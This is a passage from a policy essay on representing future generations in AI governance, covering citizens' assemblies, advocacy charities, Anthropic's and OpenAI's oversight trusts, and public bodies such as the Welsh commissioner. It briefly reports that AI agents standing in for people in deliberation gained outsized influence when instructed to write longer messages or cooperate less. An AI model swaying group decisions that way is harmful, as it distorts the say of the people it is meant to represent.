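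Choosing citizens by lot does better on motive, because nobody can win a place by pretending to care and members do not face election. But members may still lack a motive to protect future people. Tasaki and Kameyama (2024), in *Considering Future Generations in Democratic Governance*, summarise Setälä's view that inclusive deliberation can correct mistaken ideas about future people's interests but may do less to stop a group from neglecting those interests.

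The organisers can reduce that danger by asking members to take the role of future people. In a planning workshop described by the Institute of Development Studies, members who took this role worked on the transport system as a whole, while the others asked for better crèches and shorter medical waiting times. John cites a Japanese survey in which a sizeable minority of parents chose a different party when asked to vote on behalf of their children. The organisers of an AI assembly should therefore tell some or all members explicitly that they represent people born decades from now. Without that instruction, the assembly does the valuable but different job of representing the present public.

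### AI agents as stand-ins for the public

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and few people can spare three months. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could take people's places in an assembly. Each agent interviews one person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. In theory, this would let the public contribute to many more decisions, including some that depend on confidential company information.

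In the November 2026 study, 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, they took part directly in a discussion with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In another, an agent represented them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and then wrote the policy by itself. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single system. They rated being represented by an agent almost as fair as taking part directly, and the difference could have been due to chance.

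Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, and they were evenly split on whether they would prefer agents or a discussion with other people. But some felt they had lost their say after a short interview, and one wrote that the agent "was steamrolled". Four in five were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system. People who took part directly changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, slightly more than the 13.9 for those represented by agents. This suggests that people who send an agent may miss some of the learning that makes deliberation worthwhile.

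The worry about manipulation is reasonable. In 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, agents had more influence on the result if they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude had the most influence, and those based on Mistral's model had the least.

Anthis and colleagues note that agents could also represent communities or viewpoints, so someone will probably suggest an agent for future generations. The agents in the study were acceptable mainly because there was a person to interview, and an agent for future generations would have no such person. Whoever wrote its instructions would decide what people in 2090 want, and nobody from 2090 could correct it. Its model would also probably come from a company with a stake in the decision. For example, using an agent based on Claude would create a conflict of interest if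 the agency were deciding how long Anthropic must wait.

AI agents could still help a human representative by interviewing thousands of people who have tried to reverse an automated decision, far more than the representative could interview alone. The representative would then have to meet a sample of them in person and ask whether the agents reported their experiences correctly.

### Which group suits which scenario

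The best choice among the three groups depends on the danger at issue.

| Scenario | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow loss of influence | People harmed by automated decisions | Young people | Citizens chosen by lot |
| Sudden loss of control | Citizens chosen by lot | Young people | People harmed by AI |
| Extinction | Citizens chosen by lot | Young people | People harmed by AI |

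For the slow scenario, people who have fought an automated system come first because their experience is relevant and their present needs often match those of later people. Displaced workers belong in this group only if they have learned something about losing power, as the union organiser has. Young people come second because many of them will still be alive in 2080 to live with the result. A random panel would include some people from both groups, but too few to dominate its discussions.

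No group has useful experience of a sudden loss of control, and all three would depend heavily on a safety institute for knowledge. Randomly chosen citizens rank first because drawing lots keeps out people who want the seat for their own purposes, and training and an assigned role can supply some of what members lack. They rank only slightly above young people. Drawing lots only among people under 40, as John proposes, would combine the two groups and might be better than either for decisions about the waiting period. People harmed by AI rank last because their experience does not help here and, if Bostrom is right, some of them have strong reasons to want AI's benefits soon.

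The order is the same for extinction, but for a different reason. Living people can oppose extinction on their own behalf, and a random sample is the fairest way to find out how much risk they will accept. Young people would lose the most years, which gives them a strong claim to be heard but no special ability to speak for people who might never exist.

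## Advocacy bodies and company trustees

The head of the charity speaks for future people because he decided to and some donors agreed to fund him. He was not chosen by lot, and he has not lost his job to AI. AI companies have meanwhile appointed their own trustees, who have a duty to humanity's long-term interest and choose their own successors.

### Representatives who appoint themselves

Oxfam speaks for poor people who never elected it, and governments listen to it. The political theorist Laura Montanaro calls such groups self-appointed representatives. Her 2012 article *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* distinguishes the people a decision affects from those who can approve a representative or hold it to account. In an election these are roughly the same people, but a famine charity may speak for villagers while only its donors can close it down. Montanaro thinks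 self-appointed groups can improve a democracy by giving a presence to people elections leave out, provided those people gain some way to accept, reject or correct what the group says for them.

Villagers can do this with some difficulty, for instance by telling a journalist that the charity has misunderstood their problem. A body that speaks for people who will be born in 2090 can meet only half of Montanaro's standard, because those people can't do the same. The selectors can still use her distinction to ask the head of the charity who could dismiss him and for what.

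### What two courts accepted

Courts have let campaigners speak for the unborn, an example of audience recognition, but on fairly modest grounds.

In the Philippine logging case, *Oposa v. Factoran*, the Supreme Court relied on the constitutional right to "a balanced and healthful ecology" and on the idea of responsibility between generations. It reasoned that by asserting their own right to a sound environment, the children were also performing their duty to protect that right for later generations. The court did not ask whether the children understood the needs of people in 2090 or would represent them well. It sent the case back to a lower court, where the plaintiffs did not pursue it. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan has called the result a Pyrrhic victory, partly because the children could have sued for themselves and the passage about the unborn changed nothing.

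The Dutch court relied on a rule in the civil code that lets a foundation sue to protect other people's interests if its statutes commit it to those interests. Urgenda's commitment to a sustainable society met that condition. When the government appealed, the higher court found it did not need to decide whether Urgenda could speak for the unborn, since Dutch people already alive would suffer from climate change within their lifetimes. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order to cut emissions in 2019.

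In both cases, the interests of living people were enough to sustain the lawsuit. If a lock-in harmed no one until 2100, there would be no such plaintiffs, and a court would have to decide the question that the Dutch appeal judges avoided. The Dutch test would also be easy for an AI group to pass, because anyone can write "later generations" into a charity's statutes.

Recognition in court also gives a campaigner less power than the agency's seat would. Urgenda could argue its case, but the state answered and judges decided. Even so, in a 2015 case about oil exploration, the Philippine justice Marvic Leonen warned that people who sue on behalf of future generations may use up arguments that those generations would have wanted to make themselves. A board member who votes for a short waiting period in the name of people in 2090 does something similar, but the vote counts without a judge first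 weighing the argument.

### Dobson's reserved seats

There is still a good case for giving advocates real power. They chose the cause, often accepting lower pay or harm to their reputation, which is good evidence that their motives are sincere. They have usually studied the subject for years, and they face no electoral pressure to favour the present.

In *Representative Democracy and the Environment* (1996), the British political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed that parliaments reserve some seats for representatives of future generations. Because the unborn cannot elect these representatives or hold them to account, he wanted the environmental sustainability movement to do so on their behalf, reasoning that its members already take the future into account. The movement would also supply the candidates.

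Few theorists accepted this proposal. Members of the environmental movement would vote for both ordinary and reserved representatives, which violates the equality of voters. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as an environmentalist, and a mining company could pay its staff to join. Environmentalists disagree about nuclear power and about wind farms on wild hills, so the reserved members would bring present-day disputes into parliament while claiming to represent future generations. Karnein and Roser's objection to giving the young extra influence applies even more directly here, because Dobson's electorate is defined by its opinions.

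An AI version, in which Congress reserved seats for "the AI safety movement", would be worse because whoever wrote the membership rules would decide whose view counted as that of future people. Häggström and Amodei both appeal to humanity's future, but Häggström wants Anthropic to stop and Amodei wants it to continue with waiting periods.

Dobson was right, though, that representatives whom nobody can remove are dangerous. His representatives would at least have voters who would notice if they lost interest in the future, while the head of the charity has only a board and some donors to do so.

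### Three organisations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, makes the most direct claim to represent future generations. Its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says the centre was created "to put future generations into present-day technology decisions". The submission points out that the UN's seven themes for the talks all concern AI's effects on people now. CFG asks the UN to study which AI decisions later generations could reverse, require each working group to assess the effects on those generations, and appoint a permanent rapporteur for them, modelled on the Welsh commissioner.

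CFG's argument for the study is close to Thompson's trusteeship. CFG observes that allowing a system to act on its own today shapes how offices work and which skills their staff keep, which limits what anyone can undo later.

The rest of the submission covers a much wider range of topics, including energy and water use, chip supply, defence and cultural diversity. CFG also urges governments to adopt its own method of comparing the autonomy the law allows an AI system with the autonomy the system exercises in practice. Even if it is a good method, an organisation that represented future generations while recommending its own work would need someone else to check that work. The UN did not ask in its questionnaire who funds CFG or who can replace its leaders, and CFG did not include this information.

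The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has closer ties to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future deserve great, perhaps overriding, moral weight. It says it works to steer powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme risks, which is more a claim to protect future people than to represent them. It is best known for its open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Cremer and Kemp (2021) record in *Democratising Risk* that it began with $10 million from Elon Musk and later launched a $25 million AI safety programme with money from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Buterin also gave it cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars in 2021. An organisation with a gift that large doesn't need to please its next donor, but it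 also loses one of the few people who could have held it to account, which leaves that task to the institute's small board, whose members include founders.

AlgorithmWatch, based in Berlin and Zurich, criticises the longtermist movement from outside it. It investigates harms such as discrimination by automated systems and the conditions of workers who train AI, and is funded largely by grants. It does not claim to speak for the unborn. But in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that future individuals matter and that people now alive should take steps to leave them a decent world. They want today's decisions about AI to leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives".

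None of the three can have members among the people it hopes to protect. They differ in how much they need to assume about those people. AlgorithmWatch assumes they will want rights and working institutions, CFG assumes they will also want to reverse decisions they inherit, and some longtermists assume much more.

### Whose future the longtermists defend

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* from inside the field they criticise. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, two of the main centres for research on extinction and comparable disasters. They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts:

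- transhumanism, which values the transformation of humans into longer-lived and more capable beings;
- total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of well-being, including by adding happy people;
- strong longtermism, which in some situations requires the choice with the best expected effect on the far future.

Few people hold all three. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent were men and the median age was in the early thirties. The research centres are concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires and millionaires supply much of the money.

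The narrowness affects what counts as a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition covers both a humanity that died in a nuclear war and one that lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years without major new technology. A representative who held this view might tell the agency that people in 2090 need AI to advance, whatever those people would say about it. A representative who only protected future people's power to decide would leave that choice to them.

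More recent definitions use the phrase "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" without naming a goal. The philosopher Toby Ord, who uses this wording, suggests first making humanity safe, then holding a long collective discussion about its potential. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can tell what threatens our potential without some idea of what it is. They think vague definitions may even be worse than Bostrom's, because readers can't see the values behind them and object.

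One reply from defenders is that an unusual view may be correct, as opposition to slavery was when few people shared it. Cremer and Kemp accept that representativeness does not settle who is right, but argue that relying on one unusual view is risky when so much is uncertain. That seems a fair answer for research, and an even better one for a seat whose holder claims to speak for other people.

A stronger reply is that one need not be a longtermist to fear extinction. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on prevention, even if it counts only the interests of people alive today. Cremer and Kemp would largely agree, since they expect most moral theories to condemn extinction. But if people alive today have enough reason to prevent extinction, the need to prevent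 it gives longtermists no special claim to a seat, and their critics' objection still applies to futures in which people survive.

Another part of the critique is now out of date. Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that the field preferred research on safe AI to delaying or stopping AI, which they took as a sign of its attachment to technology. The Future of Life Institute's letter came fifteen months later, and campaigners for a halt are now easy to find. The field's opinions are now more varied, though its sources of money may not be. When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that the two had lost collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish it and whether they and their institutions would lose funding as a result. Such pressure on critics is a serious problem in a movement that appoints itself a representative, because its internal critics are among the few people who can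 correct it.

AlgorithmWatch attacks the reasoning more than the people. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> future people, a policy that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would save, in expectation,

10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>,

or 100 million lives. Hardly any policy for the living could compete with that. Loi and colleagues object that the probability in such sums is somebody's guess, and that multiplying it by a huge number makes it look like knowledge. They add that dignity and rights drop out because nobody can put them into the formula. They also suspect that such sums favour dangers with short causal chains. A longer chain, in which violations of rights weaken democracy until a country can no longer cooperate against a great threat, seems to them about as plausible as AI escaping control, but it gets far less attention.

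The objection to the sums is sound, and the longer chain resembles the slow loss of human influence that many safety researchers once neglected. AlgorithmWatch is less convincing when it treats very powerful AI mainly as a distraction. In September 2025 it described catastrophes as "imagined", but tests by the UK's AI Security Institute have since made such dangers much harder to dismiss. For a sudden loss of control, an advocate who ignored these results would fail the knowledge part of the similarity test, even if she understood welfare offices well.

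Selectors could ask the head of the charity the same two questions, whichever school he belongs to. Would he still defend the power of people in 2090 to decide if he expected them to choose a future he disliked? Has he ever taken a position that a major donor opposed? A transhumanist who would accept a low-technology future that its inhabitants freely chose is a better candidate than a critic of transhumanism who would forbid any other choice.

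### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Advocates outside a company usually learn about a model late. A trustee with power over the board could act while the company was still deciding whether to build it. Anthropic has the best-documented arrangement of this kind.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to help keep that balance. The trust has seats for five trustees, who are supposed to be independent and have no financial interest in the company. It holds a special share that pays nothing but lets it elect certain directors.

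According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the arrangement in 2023, the company's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. A later announcement adds that they do so "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has a say in who oversees it.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees as of October: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. One place was vacant. None of the four made a career in AI safety, unlike Paul Christiano, one of the original five trustees. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance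 rather than AI safety. "Partial" is a fair rating for the trust's knowledge in both the slow and the sudden scenario.

**Powers.** La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the company's seven founders control 50.1 percent of that vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on that committee. News reports often say instead that the trust elects four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) does.

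If the trustees and the founders disagreed, neither side could fill the deciding seat alone, and its current holder would stay. If the trustees came to believe that Anthropic's 14-day wait between generations of models was recklessly short, they could not lengthen it themselves. They could advise the board and replace three directors with people who agreed with them, but they would still need one more vote. That vote might be hard to find because, by thezvi's reading of the filing, building AI that speeds up AI development is the core of the company's business plan.

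Vacancies can weaken the trust further, because a representative that is slow to fill a seat can lose its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board before the share sale, when one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

Trustees serve one-year terms, and only their fellow trustees can decline to re-elect them. The trust itself is less secure. The 2023 account mentions "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large majorities of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had never demonstrated that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. After reading the 2026 filing, thezvi believes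 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Such a provision is defensible, since Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and a body of five people that nobody could correct would itself be a small form of lock-in. But the people who can correct it are shareholders and employees, whose wealth depends on the company. Outsiders have also found it hard to judge how easily those groups could do so. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported on October 22, four days before the filing, that the rules governing the trust were still undisclosed.

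**Conflicts of interest.** The trustees own no stake in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict, but they may still hope for a job there. Kahn reports that in August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he did his work as a trustee badly. But when an overseer moves directly into the management he oversaw, outsiders cannot know whether the prospect influenced him, and the next trustee will know that such a move is possible. A two-year ban on joining the company after leaving the trust would have prevented this.

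The trust also serves a different constituency from the agency's seat. "Humanity" includes billions of living people who may want cures soon, and the trust's stated purpose doesn't specify how trustees should weigh them against people born in 2090. Stubbs said that he wanted to help "as a grandfather", which is probably a sincere and useful motive, but it concerns grandchildren who are already alive.

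### OpenAI's foundation

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which was meant to guard the company's mission and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, dismissed Altman as chief executive. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable shares, pressed for his return. Although the board had complete legal authority, he was back within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. Better directors might have held out longer, since this board explained itself poorly and never claimed that people in 2090 required his dismissal. Anthropic's general counsel assured worried clients that the same could not happen there. The trust cannot dismiss a chief executive directly, so a repeat is less likely, but Anthropic's employees also hold shares, which have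 been worth a great deal since the listing.

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to hold back a model. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

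On paper, these powers exceed those of Anthropic's trust, because the foundation shares the choice of a deciding director with no one and its committee can stop a particular release. But the foundation is much less independent. When the new structure took effect, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both the foundation's board and the company's, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been overseeing themselves. The main exception was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who sat only on the foundation's board.

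The foundation also has a financial reason to oppose delaying a new model. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the time, and it plans to spend the proceeds on good causes such as curing diseases. A year's delay could cost it billions that it had meant for patients. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict, because their special share has no financial value.

### How they compare

| | Advocacy charity | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
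|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | Founders at first, then usually the board | Sitting trustees, in consultation with the company | Its own board |
| What it can do | Publish, lobby and sometimes sue | Elect three of seven directors and nominate a fourth | Appoint and remove the company's directors, and hold back a model |
| Who can check it | Its board, and donors who stop giving | Fellow trustees, and large majorities of shareholders | State attorneys general, who enforce charity law |
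| Main conflict of interest | Donors' priorities and the charity's own cause | Hope of a job at the company | Wealth held in company shares, and directors who sit on both boards |

The attorneys general are the only officials in the table who answer to voters, and those voters are all alive today. Still, an official who can go to court over a broken promise to humanity is better than none. Advocacy charities registered in the United States are subject to the same kind of supervision.

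The head of the charity is a stronger candidate for the agency's seat than any company trustee. If he has worked on loss of control for years and made predictions that came true, he deserves "strong" for knowledge in that scenario and at least "partial" for motive. A record of disagreeing with donors would raise his motive rating. He rates "none" for experience unless he has some from his own life, so he would have to consult people like Haddad. The selectors should give less weight to his sacrifice if he joined recently, since the cause now has rich backers and a job in it may be a good career move.

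A company trustee should not hold the seat, because the agency would be ruling on the trustee's own company. Trustees can still help from their current position. loops notes that Anthropic must warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If the same duty covered using a new model to build its successor, and trustees had to pass the warning on to the agency, whoever spoke for people in 2090 would hear about the decision before the company made it.

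## Dividing seats and powers among several representatives

The head of the charity is a strong candidate for the agency's seat, but a patient waiting for a new drug might dread his appointment, because the better he does the job, the harder he will press for longer waits. A critic might object that someone chosen to suit future people will neglect people alive today, and might prefer a candidate whom both groups would accept.

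Byskov and Hyams think an institution should balance competing interests through how it divides power, not through whom it chooses as a representative. Similarly, a union would be foolish to pick a wage negotiator because the employer likes her, since the workers would then concede twice, once in choosing her and again during negotiations.

This reply answers the objection about selection but leaves the problem to the people who design the institution, all of whom are alive today. If Congress gives future generations one seat out of nine, the other eight members can outvote its holder. Byskov and Hyams mention that some scholars want future generations to have the larger say on climate policy, because they will feel more of its effects. The same argument applies to lock-in by AI, but less well to extinction, which would kill people alive today too.

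Anja Karnein would instead favor the living. She argues that they can make themselves heard only in the present, while future people will be able to govern themselves when their time comes. Gardiner replies that putting the living first encourages what he calls the "tyranny of the contemporary", in which each generation takes modest benefits and leaves severe burdens to its successors. These burdens accumulate, so the fourth generation bears those of the three before it. Lock-in further weakens Karnein's argument, because people who cannot change what they inherit will never be fully able to govern themselves.

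### One general body or a panel for each issue

Congress must also decide how many subjects the representatives should cover. Byskov and Hyams would choose representatives issue by issue, but they accept that other considerations may favour a single body. They suggest that such a body include people with experience of each main issue.

Gardiner, who prefers a broad remit, argues that narrower reforms would end up rebuilding broad institutions. If every country created a parliamentary chamber for future generations, for example, the chambers would still have to send delegates to a joint meeting on global threats, which would look much like the global convention he proposes. His point applies to AI because an American panel can make American companies wait longer, but not their foreign rivals.

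He would also give separate representatives to people who will live in different periods. Suppose a policy speeds up medicine but slowly takes away people's influence over their governments. Someone born in 2040 might enjoy the medicine and die before the loss is complete, but someone born in 2150 would experience only the loss. A single representative of "the future" could trade away the interests of people born in 2150 without anyone noticing.

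Separate panels could easily miss a slow loss of influence. A plan to replace tax officials with AI might go to panels on taxation, employment or AI. If each panel looked only at its own part, they might all fail to notice that the state was ceasing to need its citizens. A general body could see the whole plan, but its members could not have relevant experience of every issue, so they would depend on advisers for most decisions. Byskov and Hyams doubt that advisers can supply experience.

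Combining a small permanent body with panels convened for particular decisions would work better than using either alone. The permanent body could search for threats of every kind, identify which decisions need a representative, and convene a panel with the right knowledge and experience for each one. To stop it from packing a panel with its friends, the law should require it to publish the selection criteria before it considers any candidates.

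### What happened to 25 public bodies

Michael Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, looked for public bodies that represent future generations in countries that Freedom House rates as free. He counted only those that have staff and regularly bring future people's interests to a government or parliament, across many areas of policy. He found 25 in 17 countries, most of them European, and 16 of the bodies still existed in 2022. To his knowledge, the United States has never had one at the national level.

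Rose distinguishes three types by how they choose their members.

| Type | Typical members | Number found | Still existing in 2022 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guardian | Experts with no other political post | 9 | 4 | Future Generations Commissioner for Wales |
| Internal advisory or coordinating body | Members of parliament or officials | 6 | 4 | Finland's Committee for the Future |
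| Stakeholder council | Delegates from business, unions, environmental groups and others | 10 | 8 | Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development |

Rose scored each body's formal powers, including its legal basis and its access to different branches of government. Guardians have the strongest powers on average and the lowest survival rate, although in two cases a new guardian replaced the old one. The two bodies with the highest scores, in Israel and Hungary, no longer exist, and neither do the four with the lowest. Rose suggests that politicians may see a strong guardian as a rival and a weak one as unnecessary. Members of a French council, which lasted three years, protested about its lack of influence.

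This is thin evidence for a rule that moderate powers are safest. Only two bodies were at the top of the scale, and one of the four at the bottom was a temporary body in Wales that was replaced by today's stronger commissioner. Rose also warns that formal powers are only a rough guide and do not measure a body's actual effect.

Finland's committee, which dates from 1993, has lasted longest. It consists of 17 members of parliament, drawn from all parties in proportion to their seats. It has little formal power over legislation, but the government has tended to adopt its responses to official reports on the future. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, attribute its long life to broad support from the start and to powers that were large enough to matter but too small to provoke a challenge. The drawback is that its members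 answer to today's voters, whose short-term interests are the reason for having such a committee.

### Israel, Hungary and Wales

Candidates for Israel's commissioner needed a degree in a relevant field, five years' work in it and two years away from politics. A public committee examined them and nominated at least two. The Speaker of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, then appointed one with the agreement of a parliamentary committee. The rules did not require candidates to have experienced anything like the harms future people might face.

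The commissioner could propose bills and delay other people's. Rose calls the power to delay a suspensive veto, while Jones and colleagues call it an effective veto. Both may be fair, because a long enough delay can kill a bill when a parliament runs out of time. The first commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, said he had tried to keep the widest possible range of choices open for future people instead of working out their particular interests. That is close to the trusteeship Dennis Thompson defends, but it did not save the office. Nobody replaced Shoham when his five-year term ended, apparently because of the budget, but members of parliament also complained that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. The law stayed in force for some time while the post was vacant, so opponents did not have to win a vote to repeal it.

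Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, who started work in 2008, had to be a lawyer with expertise in environmental or conservation law. Anyone who had held political office or belonged to a party in the previous four years was ineligible. Parliament elected the ombudsman. The ombudsman investigated complaints from the public, could go to court, and could order people to stop damaging the environment, with police enforcement if needed. Jones and colleagues report more than 200 substantive cases a year, many of them successful.

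Hungary's constitution protected the ombudsman for future generations, but the Fidesz party won an election and drafted a new constitution. This merged the country's four ombudsmen into one office, where the representative of future generations became a deputy with far weaker powers and a much smaller budget. Rose notes that the deputy can reach the government only through the head of the office. Jones and colleagues think the ombudsman's interventions against business and government had probably created pressure to weaken the post. They add that the public may not have known or cared enough about the post to defend it, even though it had helped many individuals.

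Wales has had a commissioner since February 2016, under its Well-being of Future Generations Act. Ministers appoint the commissioner for a single seven-year term. The office advises public bodies, reviews how well they consider the long term, and makes recommendations. The Act lets public bodies decline a recommendation for a good reason if they publish that reason, although Jones and colleagues write that they have to follow the recommendations. The office still uses its power of review, as in Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) on Project Ynni.

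Jones and colleagues point to two advantages in Wales. Politicians there supported the idea across party lines, and they had just watched the British government scrap its Sustainable Development Commission, which had no statutory protection, so they put their own commissioner in law. The office has since survived a change of government. In May 2026, soon after the leader of Plaid Cymru became First Minister, the current commissioner, Derek Walker, described his job as challenging the government on its obligations to future generations (*A Warning from the Future*, 2026).

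The office's achievements are harder to assess. Price, in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*, credits it with getting more Welsh vegetables into school meals and making the government tackle all kinds of river pollution. A seaweed farm also used the Act to win an appeal against a short-term licence. Nobody knows which of these changes would have happened anyway, and none required a minister to give up anything very valuable.

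Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old in 2050, who thanks people today for their bold choices and says that Wales is "top of the world". The foreword is a charming way to make readers think about the future, but the office wrote the thanks itself. This is a small example of why claims about what future people would accept need outside scrutiny.

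Walker does not think his office is enough. Before the May election he asked the Welsh parliament to set up a Committee for the Future like Finland's, according to Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*. A guardian and a committee could protect each other, because the guardian can criticise ministers on whom committee members' careers may depend, and the committee gives the guardian allies with votes in parliament.

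### The EU strategy and the missing UN envoy

In 2025, 150 randomly chosen citizens from across the European Union spent three sessions discussing fairness between generations. *Reflections from the European Citizens’ Panel on Intergenerational Fairness* (Winzer, 2025) quotes their proposal for an independent council to represent future generations in EU policymaking. One part of the council would be made up of experts, to keep the debate factual, and the other of citizens chosen by lot, to add everyday perspectives and make the council more acceptable to the public.

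The European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (March 2026) drew on the panel's work but left out the council. It promises a fairness index, continued checks on how new policies affect young people, and a progress report in early 2028. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026), an assessment by a campaign group that supports the council, calls the omission surprising and notes that the strategy creates no legal obligations. Without the council, the EU has nobody whose only job is to speak for people not yet born. Its commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, is also responsible for youth, culture and sport.

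The United Nations has defined the role of a special envoy for future generations but has not appointed one. In September 2024 its members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations and took note of a proposal for the envoy, who would promote long-term thinking across the organisation. Officials finished the terms of reference and a budget by July 2025. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page that tracks the proposal, says the appointment is "temporarily on hold" because of reforms and a shortage of money. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that the budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025 and that it was still vacant in August 2026. The General Assembly will review the declaration in 2028.

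Gardiner would not be satisfied even if the UN filled the post, since he regards an envoy as at most temporarily useful and "woefully inadequate" to the scale of the problem. The envoy never had the chance to antagonize anyone, so excessive power cannot explain the failure. The delay shows that a representative needs funding that does not depend on a new decision every year, such as a fixed share of the fees AI companies pay to the agency.

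### Whether any of these bodies covers AI

Some institutions created to represent future generations have had remits that partly cover AI risk. The remit of Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations included science and technology, and the notes to the law mentioned genetic engineering, but the office closed long before today's AI systems appeared. Finland's Committee for the Future has to consider the effects of new technology. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations dealt with the environment.

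Wales has gone furthest. The commissioner's latest annual report has a section on AI, and he has also called for a temporary halt to AI data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models (Future Generations Wales, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A pause in Wales would affect Welsh land and electricity, but it would not stop a company in California from using a new model to build the next one.

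The EU strategy calls for advice from an existing ethics group on AI and on "Fair Digital Futures". Its other references to AI mainly concern skills, innovation and competitiveness. *Europe is finally thinking about the future* (Natale, 2026) criticises the strategy for treating powerful technologies almost entirely as economic opportunities and saying little about who should control them. Natale sees the ethics group as a way to correct this. But the group can only advise, and the strategy gives it no mandate to represent future people.

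None of these bodies can delay a decision about self-improving AI. Jones and colleagues recommend that any new institution have an explicit mandate to consider technological threats to human survival, since most of the bodies they studied looked only at the environment. The agency's mandate should also explicitly include permanent loss of control and a slow loss of influence, which a mandate limited to survival would not cover because people could survive both.

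### When totals and minimum scores disagree

Suppose the selectors are considering a safety institute, a group of people harmed by AI and an advocacy charity. They score each candidate from 0 (none) to 3 (strong) on foresight, experience, motive and how well others can check its conduct, for example through audits and published reasons. Foresight is the knowledge part of the similarity test.

The scores below are invented to show how the choice of rule changes the result, and some are higher than real candidates would deserve. For example, the group harmed by AI gets a 1 for experience of a sudden loss of control because one member grew up under a dictatorship; being falsely accused of fraud by a computer would not have earned the point.

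| Scenario and candidate | Foresight | Experience | Motive | Checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sudden loss of control** | | | | | |
| Safety institute | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Harmed public | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
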